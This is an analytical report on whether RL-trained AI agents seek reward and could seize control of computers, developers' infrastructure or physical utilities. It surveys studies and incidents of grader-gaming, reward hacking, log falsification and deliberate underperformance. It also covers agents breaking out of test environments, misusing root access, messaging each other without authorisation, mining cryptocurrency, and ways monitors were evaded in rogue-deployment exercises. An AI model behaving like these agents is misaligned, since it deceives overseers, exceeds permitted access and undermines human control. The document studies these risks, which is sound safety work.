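RL can make language models reason more about how people or programs will grade them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 during part of its RL, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the given scenario. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, although its training had included no such tests. Metagaming more broadly also rose on hard engineering tasks, and the model searched its environment for a grader more often.

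Reasoning about a grader doesn't necessarily change behaviour. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately, and could falsify the copy. Over training, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a causal effect. They took several snapshots of o3 from its RL training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy got the same material with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

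grader gap = (use of the style when the grader favours it) − (use of the style when the leadership favours it)

If the copies used the style 80 per cent and 30 per cent of the time, for instance, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored the documents would have a gap near zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. The grader gap generally rose from the early snapshots to the late ones. Gaps between authorities other than the grader, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. Honesty followed the same pattern. In the late snapshot, what the model had learned about the grader affected whether it broke a promise to a supervisor far more than in the early one.

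To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. The gap was 86 points for this version and 33 points for the unmodified model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL leaves a model with only task-specific habits, because changing what the model believed about the grader changed what it did. They don't quite show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The experiments mostly concern choices about how to do a task, though in one example, a snapshot from late in training was told to produce a random odd number and answered 4 after seeing a stray note that the grader rewarded even numbers. Turner's definition requires a model to make that sort of choice reliably. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake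 from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

Safety training doesn't consistently remove the tendency. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 late in this RL stage with the version that OpenAI released:

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded values break a limit, and the model can falsify the log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Scoring too well will block the model's deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

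In the log test, the model may have come to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which happened.

### Reward hacking and what it spreads to

A model can reward hack without being a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that marks difficult tests as skipped out of habit, without reasoning about reward. Hacking still matters to the dispute between Turner and Christiano, because it shows that RL can teach a model to score well without doing the task as intended.

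RL doesn't always find reward hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the group could not get high rates of hacking from any training run it could feasibly study. Many apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found very little successful hacking in the part of o3's training that they examined.

When a model does learn to hack, it may begin to misbehave in other ways too. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reported such a case in training environments of the kind the company uses for its own products. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a more limited effect. A version of o3-mini that had learned to reward hack also sabotaged oversight more often. Training GPT-4o on examples of hacking produced no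 misalignment on the main measure, though it increased the activity of an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona".

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. This is weak evidence against the spread of misbehaviour, because o3 had hardly been hacking.

### OpenAI's review of a training run

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later used monitoring models to search the written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents probed outside the task more often as the run went on. They searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested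 the limits of their tools.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a social media post show a particular update time, though the interface offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, which give full control of a machine, and used them to change the time. Another agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Both agents received a positive reward.

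Turner's account explains these cases well, since reward strengthened what the agents had been doing, which was breaking through their limits. Christiano's does too, since the score had diverged from the intended task and training optimized for the score. Which account is right may not matter much for the question of control, because gaining control of a machine had become a useful way to finish ordinary tasks, even within a single task.

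OpenAI also found agents communicating without permission. It trains its models to delegate work to helper agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents that lacked the tool communicated through a shared system instead. One would leave a note there, often as a memory aid for itself, and others would find it and infer that they could exchange information the same way. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

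OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, which rewards cooperation. That is plausible, but training also reinforced the improvised messages directly, so the two causes are hard to separate. A similar model trained without the collaboration tool would be a useful comparison. Both trends come from a single run, and OpenAI published the rates only as charts. Some of the rise in probing could also come from growing skill, because a more capable agent finds more opportunities to probe.

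The July tests provide a clearer case of agents working to satisfy a grader. Many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer, because they had read that the grader also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the extra work gained them nothing. Some agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Habit alone is a poor explanation for why agents would work for days in an unfamiliar setting to satisfy a scoring rule that wasn't in use.

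### How far ahead do these agents look?

Even an agent that works for its grader has little reason to seize lasting control unless it gives weight to the distant future. The most widely cited time horizons come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12.

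The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 update, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

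The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons are also shorter for messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

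These figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how far ahead a model plans or how long it runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as one long task. A long time horizon is therefore evidence that a model can keep to one goal through many dependent steps, which any long plan requires, but it doesn't show that the model gives any weight to what happens after the task.

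That limit affects which kinds of control would increase an agent's reward. In the earlier calculation, seizing control increased reward beyond 90 steps, and a long software job can easily take more steps than that. An agent that has learned to maximise its score on each task therefore has reason to take over a test machine for an hour, but reward gives it no reason to keep the machine for a year, because the reward stops when the job ends. It is harder to know whether a trained model's aims also stop then, because training doesn't test what the model would do afterwards.

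### Which assumptions do current agents meet?

The table sets agents of 2026 against the long planning horizon that Cohen and colleagues' argument needs and against its six assumptions.

| Condition | Do current agents meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Long planning horizon | Not shown | Training usually counts reward within one task, and time horizons measure difficulty |
| Forms good hypotheses about the source of reward | Partly | Models reason about graders in detail, but in July 2026 many worked for days on a false assumption |
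| Plans rationally and values information | Partly | Agents probe their surroundings for useful facts, but on long tasks they still lose track of decisions and drift from their goals |
| Has no strong bias towards the intended task | Partly | o3 sided with the grader more as RL went on, though safety training reduced metagaming in some tests |
| Can test cheaply | Mostly, in a changed form | Probing costs a few actions, and training compares the scores of honest and dishonest attempts even if the agent never sees them |
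| Has actions available that could secure its reward | Partly | Some agents have gained control of the machines they worked on, which is far less than lasting control over the people who set the reward |
| Beats weaker opponents | Not met | The assumption concerns agents much more capable than people at such a contest, and OpenAI's staff were able to stop the July runs |

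## How could agents gain control of the computers they run on?

An agent can gain control of computers because people grant it control or because it takes more than they granted. Suppose the server company gives its agent an administrator account for 200 machines, and the managers gradually stop checking what it does with them. They have granted it control of those machines, perhaps without ever deciding to. If the agent also uses the account to start another machine that nobody approved, and leaves it off the company's list, it has taken control of that one. Most unauthorised control would probably begin this way, with permissions that someone gave for ordinary work.

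### What taking control requires

To run its own job on the company's servers, the agent needs access, meaning a working connection to the machines. It also needs authority, meaning an account with permission to do what it is trying to do, because a connection may only let it read files. The job must use only spare computing power, because an engineer will investigate if customer traffic slows down. The agent also has to go unnoticed for as long as its plan takes.

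The more steps a plan has, the harder it is for an agent to carry it out unnoticed. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of attracting attention, an agent gets through 100 steps unnoticed 37 per cent of the time and through 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are rarely independent. If the company's monitoring misses one group of machines entirely, taking more steps on those machines doesn't make the agent more likely to be caught. A mediocre monitor that covers every machine may therefore protect better against a long plan than an excellent one that misses some.

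An AI developer's own systems come closest to meeting all four conditions. 80,000 Hours' video *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that agents inside these companies can usually use the same tools as the employee they work for, including tools for starting new jobs on cloud computers. The companies also have enormous amounts of computing power. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026, so one more would be easy to overlook.

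Developers also use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that at this stage a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, might start a rogue deployment (agents running without the company's knowledge or approval) or try to corrupt its successor's training. Tests just before release would come too late to prevent either. According to Pistillo and colleagues, every incident in the first real-world series of serious but containable loss-of-control incidents, including the intrusion into Hugging Face, began with internal use.

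Developers can still restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. An agent would need them to copy the model elsewhere. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but in May 2026 it was unclear whether the rule had taken effect. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

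In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it running. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR assessed companies rather than single models because a company's safeguards partly determine whether an attempt succeeds.

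METR grouped the six facts behind its judgement under means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). The table gives the main findings under each heading, as described by METR's *Progress Report* (2026) and 80,000 Hours.

| | Makes a rogue deployment more plausible | Makes it less plausible |
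|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was cheap to check | Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when asked to tell 16 effective strategies for subverting its monitoring from 16 ineffective ones |
| Motive | Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task, once it was hard enough | METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
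| Opportunity | A METR researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort | Monitors caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, and models relied on written reasoning, which monitors can read, for hard tasks |

The models did best when they could make a small change, immediately see whether it helped, and try again. The strongest completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that take a professional 10 to 20 hours. An agent running a hidden deployment gets less feedback, and a single mistake can expose the deployment. On such work, agents made obvious errors, such as giving incoherent justifications. They also did badly at open-ended work that didn't require hiding. In a test described by 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in any of four runs.

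METR found a narrower motive than the one in Cohen and colleagues' argument. Agents often work with limited computing power, so taking more can help them finish a task. In one case that 80,000 Hours recounts, Opus 4.6 was told to use the older model GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, then found a different, free model online. In another case, a model that had obtained the answer key deliberately made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might expose it.

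An agent with only this motive would have no use for a rogue deployment once its task was over, although a job it had started might keep running. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents of cheating, overreach and deception in METR's report. METR drew them from published reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. They show what agents have done but not how often, because nobody sampled them from agents' ordinary work.

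The evidence on whether agents would have the opportunity comes largely from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that an agent might be able to start an unmonitored deployment big enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. Anything more ambitious would need many actions, and he expected Anthropic to catch the agent within days, or weeks at most, and then be able to find and undo most of the damage.

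Rein's success probably overstates what a model could have done. METR says monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, and none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Monitoring would protect much less against a model that could.

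METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It later wrote in a summary that agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both conclusions are judgements. METR could consider a rogue deployment plausible without any agent having started one, and its belief that a large one would fail rests partly on agents' poor performance at related tasks.

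### Limits of the assessment

The companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and then dropped out. They could also redact that information, and METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to the conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected these choices. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, although they did have that right under some earlier arrangements.

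A larger gap is that Rein's exercise took place only at Anthropic. METR had information from the other three about their monitoring, but that is weaker evidence than watching somebody try to defeat the monitoring. The report also can't show how quickly the danger had grown. Secure AI Now writes that agents lacked the means, motive and opportunity six months earlier, but METR had made no comparable assessment then.

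METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In early December, METR's homepage showed no second report, but it listed separate tests of internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer work on narrower questions.

In one of these, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research and development (R&D) at a single company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section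 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

The finding that rogue deployments wouldn't be robust is therefore about models from February and March, and nobody has published an update covering all four companies. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, so the finding becomes less reassuring with time. Cotra, who co-led the spring assessment, adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. The heads of frontier AI companies have since committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

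### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

At least one agent has taken computing power for an unauthorised purpose during its own training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a language-model agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team. During reinforcement learning, ROME's developers found that it had diverted graphics chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba cloud server to an outside computer. The developers warn that such a connection can weaken the server's defences and human supervision. They say the mining also raised their costs and exposed them to legal and reputational risk.

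ROME met three of the four conditions for taking control because of where it ran. It had access to powerful machines, enough authority to run programs on them, and chips that its developers had already paid for. It did not meet the fourth condition, going unnoticed.

The developers describe the behaviour as spontaneous, and its cause remains unclear. ROME may have treated money or an outside connection as useful for reaching some goal, as the argument about instrumental goals would predict. But coins only help with a coding task if the agent can spend them. ROME might instead have reproduced instructions for mining software, which are common in its training text, and RL might have failed to discourage this. It would be easier to tell these explanations apart if we knew what ROME wrote in its reasoning at the time, whether attempts that included mining scored better, where the coins went,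 and whether ROME started again after an interruption.

The developers' account is good evidence that an agent can start using computers in unauthorised ways during training, but much weaker evidence that ROME was trying to gain power. A far-sighted agent that wanted to keep its computing power would have had good reason not to mine cryptocurrency on its developer's chips, because doing so is conspicuous.

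### How much control are developers handing over?

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use the term "Handoff" for AI companies' delegation of AI R&D to their internal agents. They divide Handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Handoff would be complete when agents develop their successors without any human direction, work, review or approval. The researchers report that companies expect to reach this point in 2027 or 2028.

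AI companies have gone furthest in delegating this work to agents. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures don't measure who directs the work, but Anthropic also estimates how independently its agents operate. It says Claude "leads" a task when Claude completes most of it from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic did not find Claude operating fully autonomously in any part of the work it measured.

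Faster agents give a company more reason to automate the steps people still perform. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of work and 20 hours of human review. If agents do the work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours. Doubling their speed would then save only four more hours, while giving the review to agents that are ten times as fast as people would save 18. As agents improve, a company that keeps human review therefore becomes slower relative to competitors that automate it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

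AI systems already do much of the review. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitoring models flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, which is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' runs for review.

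Human review can work even when people read such a small share of the transcripts, but only if the AI systems before it select the right ones. Suppose ten transcripts out of 50 million reveal something dangerous. A person who read 50 at random would almost certainly miss all ten. If the monitors flagged nine of them and the filters passed eight of those on to human reviewers, the reviewers would miss only two.

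Evidence on how well monitoring tools and human reviewers work is incomplete. Pistillo and colleagues note that Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring tools by planting failures in real agent transcripts, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

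A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if both run on the same model. Developers can check for this by showing the monitor invented examples of misconduct and counting how many it flags. 80,000 Hours reported in May that companies were not yet running such tests at scale, because most didn't consider collusion between models a problem.

An agent can keep acting even after monitoring correctly flags it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a surge in transcripts to review. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000. They accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, which would probably make the delay much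 shorter, but they doubt it would be short enough in a severe incident.

People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but their approval doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly favouring. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option without it.

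Pistillo and colleagues most fear a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent that helps to train or test its successor could pass on its misalignment, and the successor could do the same more skilfully. As support, they cite agents' attempts to break into government websites and other companies' systems. Those attempts show that agents sometimes exceed their limits, but not that an agent has shaped its successor's goals. There is much stronger evidence that people are giving up direct control than that an agent is exploiting the change.

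### Do people keep the skills they need for oversight?

Handing work over to agents can also make it harder to take back. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails.

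At the server company, an engineer might begin by reading every change the agent proposes. The agent is nearly always right and asks for approval 60 times a day, so the engineer starts to approve changes after a glance. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. A year later, the engineer has rarely had to diagnose a fault from scratch, and a new colleague has never done it. Both might miss a bad change even if they read it carefully. If the company uses their approvals as training data, the next agent could also learn that the mistakes they approved were acceptable.

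Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite provides some direct evidence of the shortcuts. In it, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent that has learned to reward hack can exploit the second assumption. Other studies found that experts rely too much on AI, particularly just outside their own specialism.

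The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct, because it comes largely from older kinds of automation and from other AI tools. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but this is weak evidence about whether an engineer can still investigate a server fault. Agents that can do most of a developer's work are also too new for anyone to have studied the people overseeing them over many years. Some of the harm may be avoidable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think, rotating reviewers, and regular practice of the underlying skills.

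Any loss of skill among staff would weaken the protection that METR relied on in the spring. A large rogue deployment would have failed because the company could investigate it and shut it down. Investigating it takes people who can understand transcripts, access records and computing bills. If staff can no longer do that without help, they may have to give the job to agents running on the same model that is under investigation.

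## Could an agent take control of power, water and other physical systems?

Even if the server agent controlled every machine in its data centre, people would still supply the electricity and run the cooling plant. Staff locked out of the machines could still cut the power. An agent that planned years ahead would therefore have reason to want control of physical systems as well as computers. So far, both people and AI models have shown much more skill at interrupting such systems than at running them.

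### How software moves pumps and breakers

An industrial control system is the set of computers and devices that runs physical equipment. Engineers call this operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) that handles email, billing and files. Programmable logic controllers run much of this equipment. AFCEA, a US defence electronics association, describes them as specialised industrial computers that read sensors and automate equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves.

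In a town's water tower, for example, a sensor measures the depth of the water. The controller starts a pump when the depth drops below three metres and stops it when the depth reaches five metres. An operator in a control room watches the level on a screen and can change the two limits. An engineer can load a new program into the controller. The control room may be connected to the utility's office network, and suppliers may have remote access for maintenance. An intruder who gets in through either connection may be able to reach the pump's controller.

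Some safeguards work even if an intruder controls the software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Staff can also go to the pump, disconnect the controller and turn the valves by hand, but only if they know something is wrong. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes attacks on US controllers in which intruders altered the data on operators' screens.

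### Stopping a system and running it

Running a water system is harder than disrupting it, because the operator has to keep every essential piece of equipment working, while a saboteur can pick the weakest. An intruder may be able to interrupt a town's water by changing one setting at one pumping station. An agent trying to run the supply for a year against the utility's wishes would have to keep the pressure and chlorine right as demand changed, have chemicals delivered, get worn parts replaced, and prevent the staff from taking back the pumps.

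Even sabotage requires an understanding of the machinery as well as access to it. Help Net Security contrasts two attacks in Israel. In one, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at a food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other, malware aimed at water plants deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to do the damage. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing how the machinery will respond is harder, and an agent running a plant would need that knowledge all the time.

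Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on the agent keeping control of infrastructure, because the agent can't collect reward with the power off. If it blacked out the region, backup generators would keep its servers running only until the fuel ran out.

Disruption could still be useful to such an agent. If it had its own power supply, it might cut off everyone else's to keep them from responding. It might also threaten a blackout to get what it wanted, but the threat would work only while the agent could carry it out, and the people it threatened would start disconnecting controllers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that disruption can also make people lose control without any AI system gaining it. A successful attack on a power grid is therefore good evidence that AI could do serious harm, but much weaker evidence that an agent could keep itself running over the long term.

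### What skilled attackers achieved in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They opened breakers at dozens of substations and damaged equipment the companies used for remote control. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the training organisation SANS, concluded that the intruders had gained access more than six months earlier.

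Staff gave up on the remote controls and restored power within about six hours by travelling to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The companies then ran their networks with less automation for months. A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

A capable human team spent months preparing the 2015 attack, which disrupted power for a few hours. The team didn't try to direct the electricity anywhere, and no attacker is known to have run a power grid for its own purposes while the grid's operators resisted. An AI agent might work faster than that team, but speed alone wouldn't stop a crew from driving to a substation to restore power.

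Manual recovery depends on a crew that can still run the network without automation, so Mitchell and colleagues' worry about fading skills applies to utilities too. Practice can help maintain those skills. SANS describes Locked Shields, an exercise in Tallinn in which mostly military teams have to keep infrastructure running while an adversary is already inside it.

### How far models get in simulated plants

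The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Experts build a series of weaknesses into each range, and the model starts as an intruder who has just got into the network. To solve the range, it has to work through the weaknesses to reach a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system.

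AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the test barely measured its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower. In June, Anthropic published AISI's findings on early versions of Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5.

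| Model | The Last Ones (corporate network) | Cooling Tower (industrial system) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved; stuck on IT sections |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved; stuck on IT steps |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos 5, early versions | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Not solved; reached two of seven OT milestones |

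Mythos 5 did worse on Cooling Tower than the model it replaced, which is odd because the two performed similarly on AISI's other tests. Chance may partly explain this, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. AISI drew no strong conclusion about what Mythos 5 could do to industrial systems without human help.

The ranges are easier than most real targets because they are small, nobody defends them, and models are not penalised for setting off alerts. Models also begin with access and an objective. AISI has since built another corporate range, "Doing Life", with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. By June no model had solved it, although the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. On the other hand, AISI limits how much computation models can use, and expects they would do better with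 more.

The larger gap for the argument about control is that Cooling Tower doesn't test whether a model could keep a plant running for a month while the staff tried to take it back. Mythos Preview's three successes are evidence that a model can get through a poorly defended industrial network and cause damage, but not that it could operate the plant afterward.

The June scores probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. Earlier models failed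 Cooling Tower on its IT sections, where better general hacking skill should help most. It is less clear how much that skill would help with the machinery itself.

### Plans for industrial attacks

Planning an attack is a narrower skill, and some models are already very good at it. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study by Frenos, which tests the security of industrial systems. Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Its nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

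Three of the models that Frenos classed as frontier produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others in that class succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent, less often than the strongest foreign open-weight model, at 36.2 per cent. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 per cent. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker results reflect a lack of ability, refusals or something about the setup. The software that guided the models was fairly simple, and a Frenos co-founder thinks better software could have improved their scores.

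Frenos sells protection against such attacks, so its framing of the results calls for some caution. A plan on paper also doesn't show what happens when a pump responds unexpectedly, and real industrial systems can react badly to unfamiliar traffic or commands. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could interrupt a service. This sensitivity makes accidental disruption more likely, but it also makes quiet, lasting control harder, because an agent exploring a plant could shut it down by mistake and alert the staff.

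*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in tests on actual devices, Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities and other industries use.

### AI in attacks on real utilities

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One target was the water utility in Monterrey. According to Help Net Security, the intruder was looking for data to steal until learning that the network was connected to industrial systems.

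According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, Claude had no briefing on industrial systems but recognised one server as a gateway to equipment near the utility's water and drainage operations, and judged it an important target. Claude then made a large automated attempt to log in, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control network. The case shows that a model can supply knowledge its user lacks, but the intruder still chose to attack, and reasonably good passwords were enough to protect the gateway.

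In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that intruders were targeting Siemens controllers in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies thought the activity was probably reconnaissance for later attacks. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers.

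The physical effects were small. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that hackers affected water pressure in some towns, where officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers also shut down a British power plant for four days, with no effect on the country's wider supply. Nobody has disclosed what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached, so the shutdown is weak evidence about AI. It lasted much longer than the Ukrainian blackout, but customers can get power from elsewhere while a single plant is offline.

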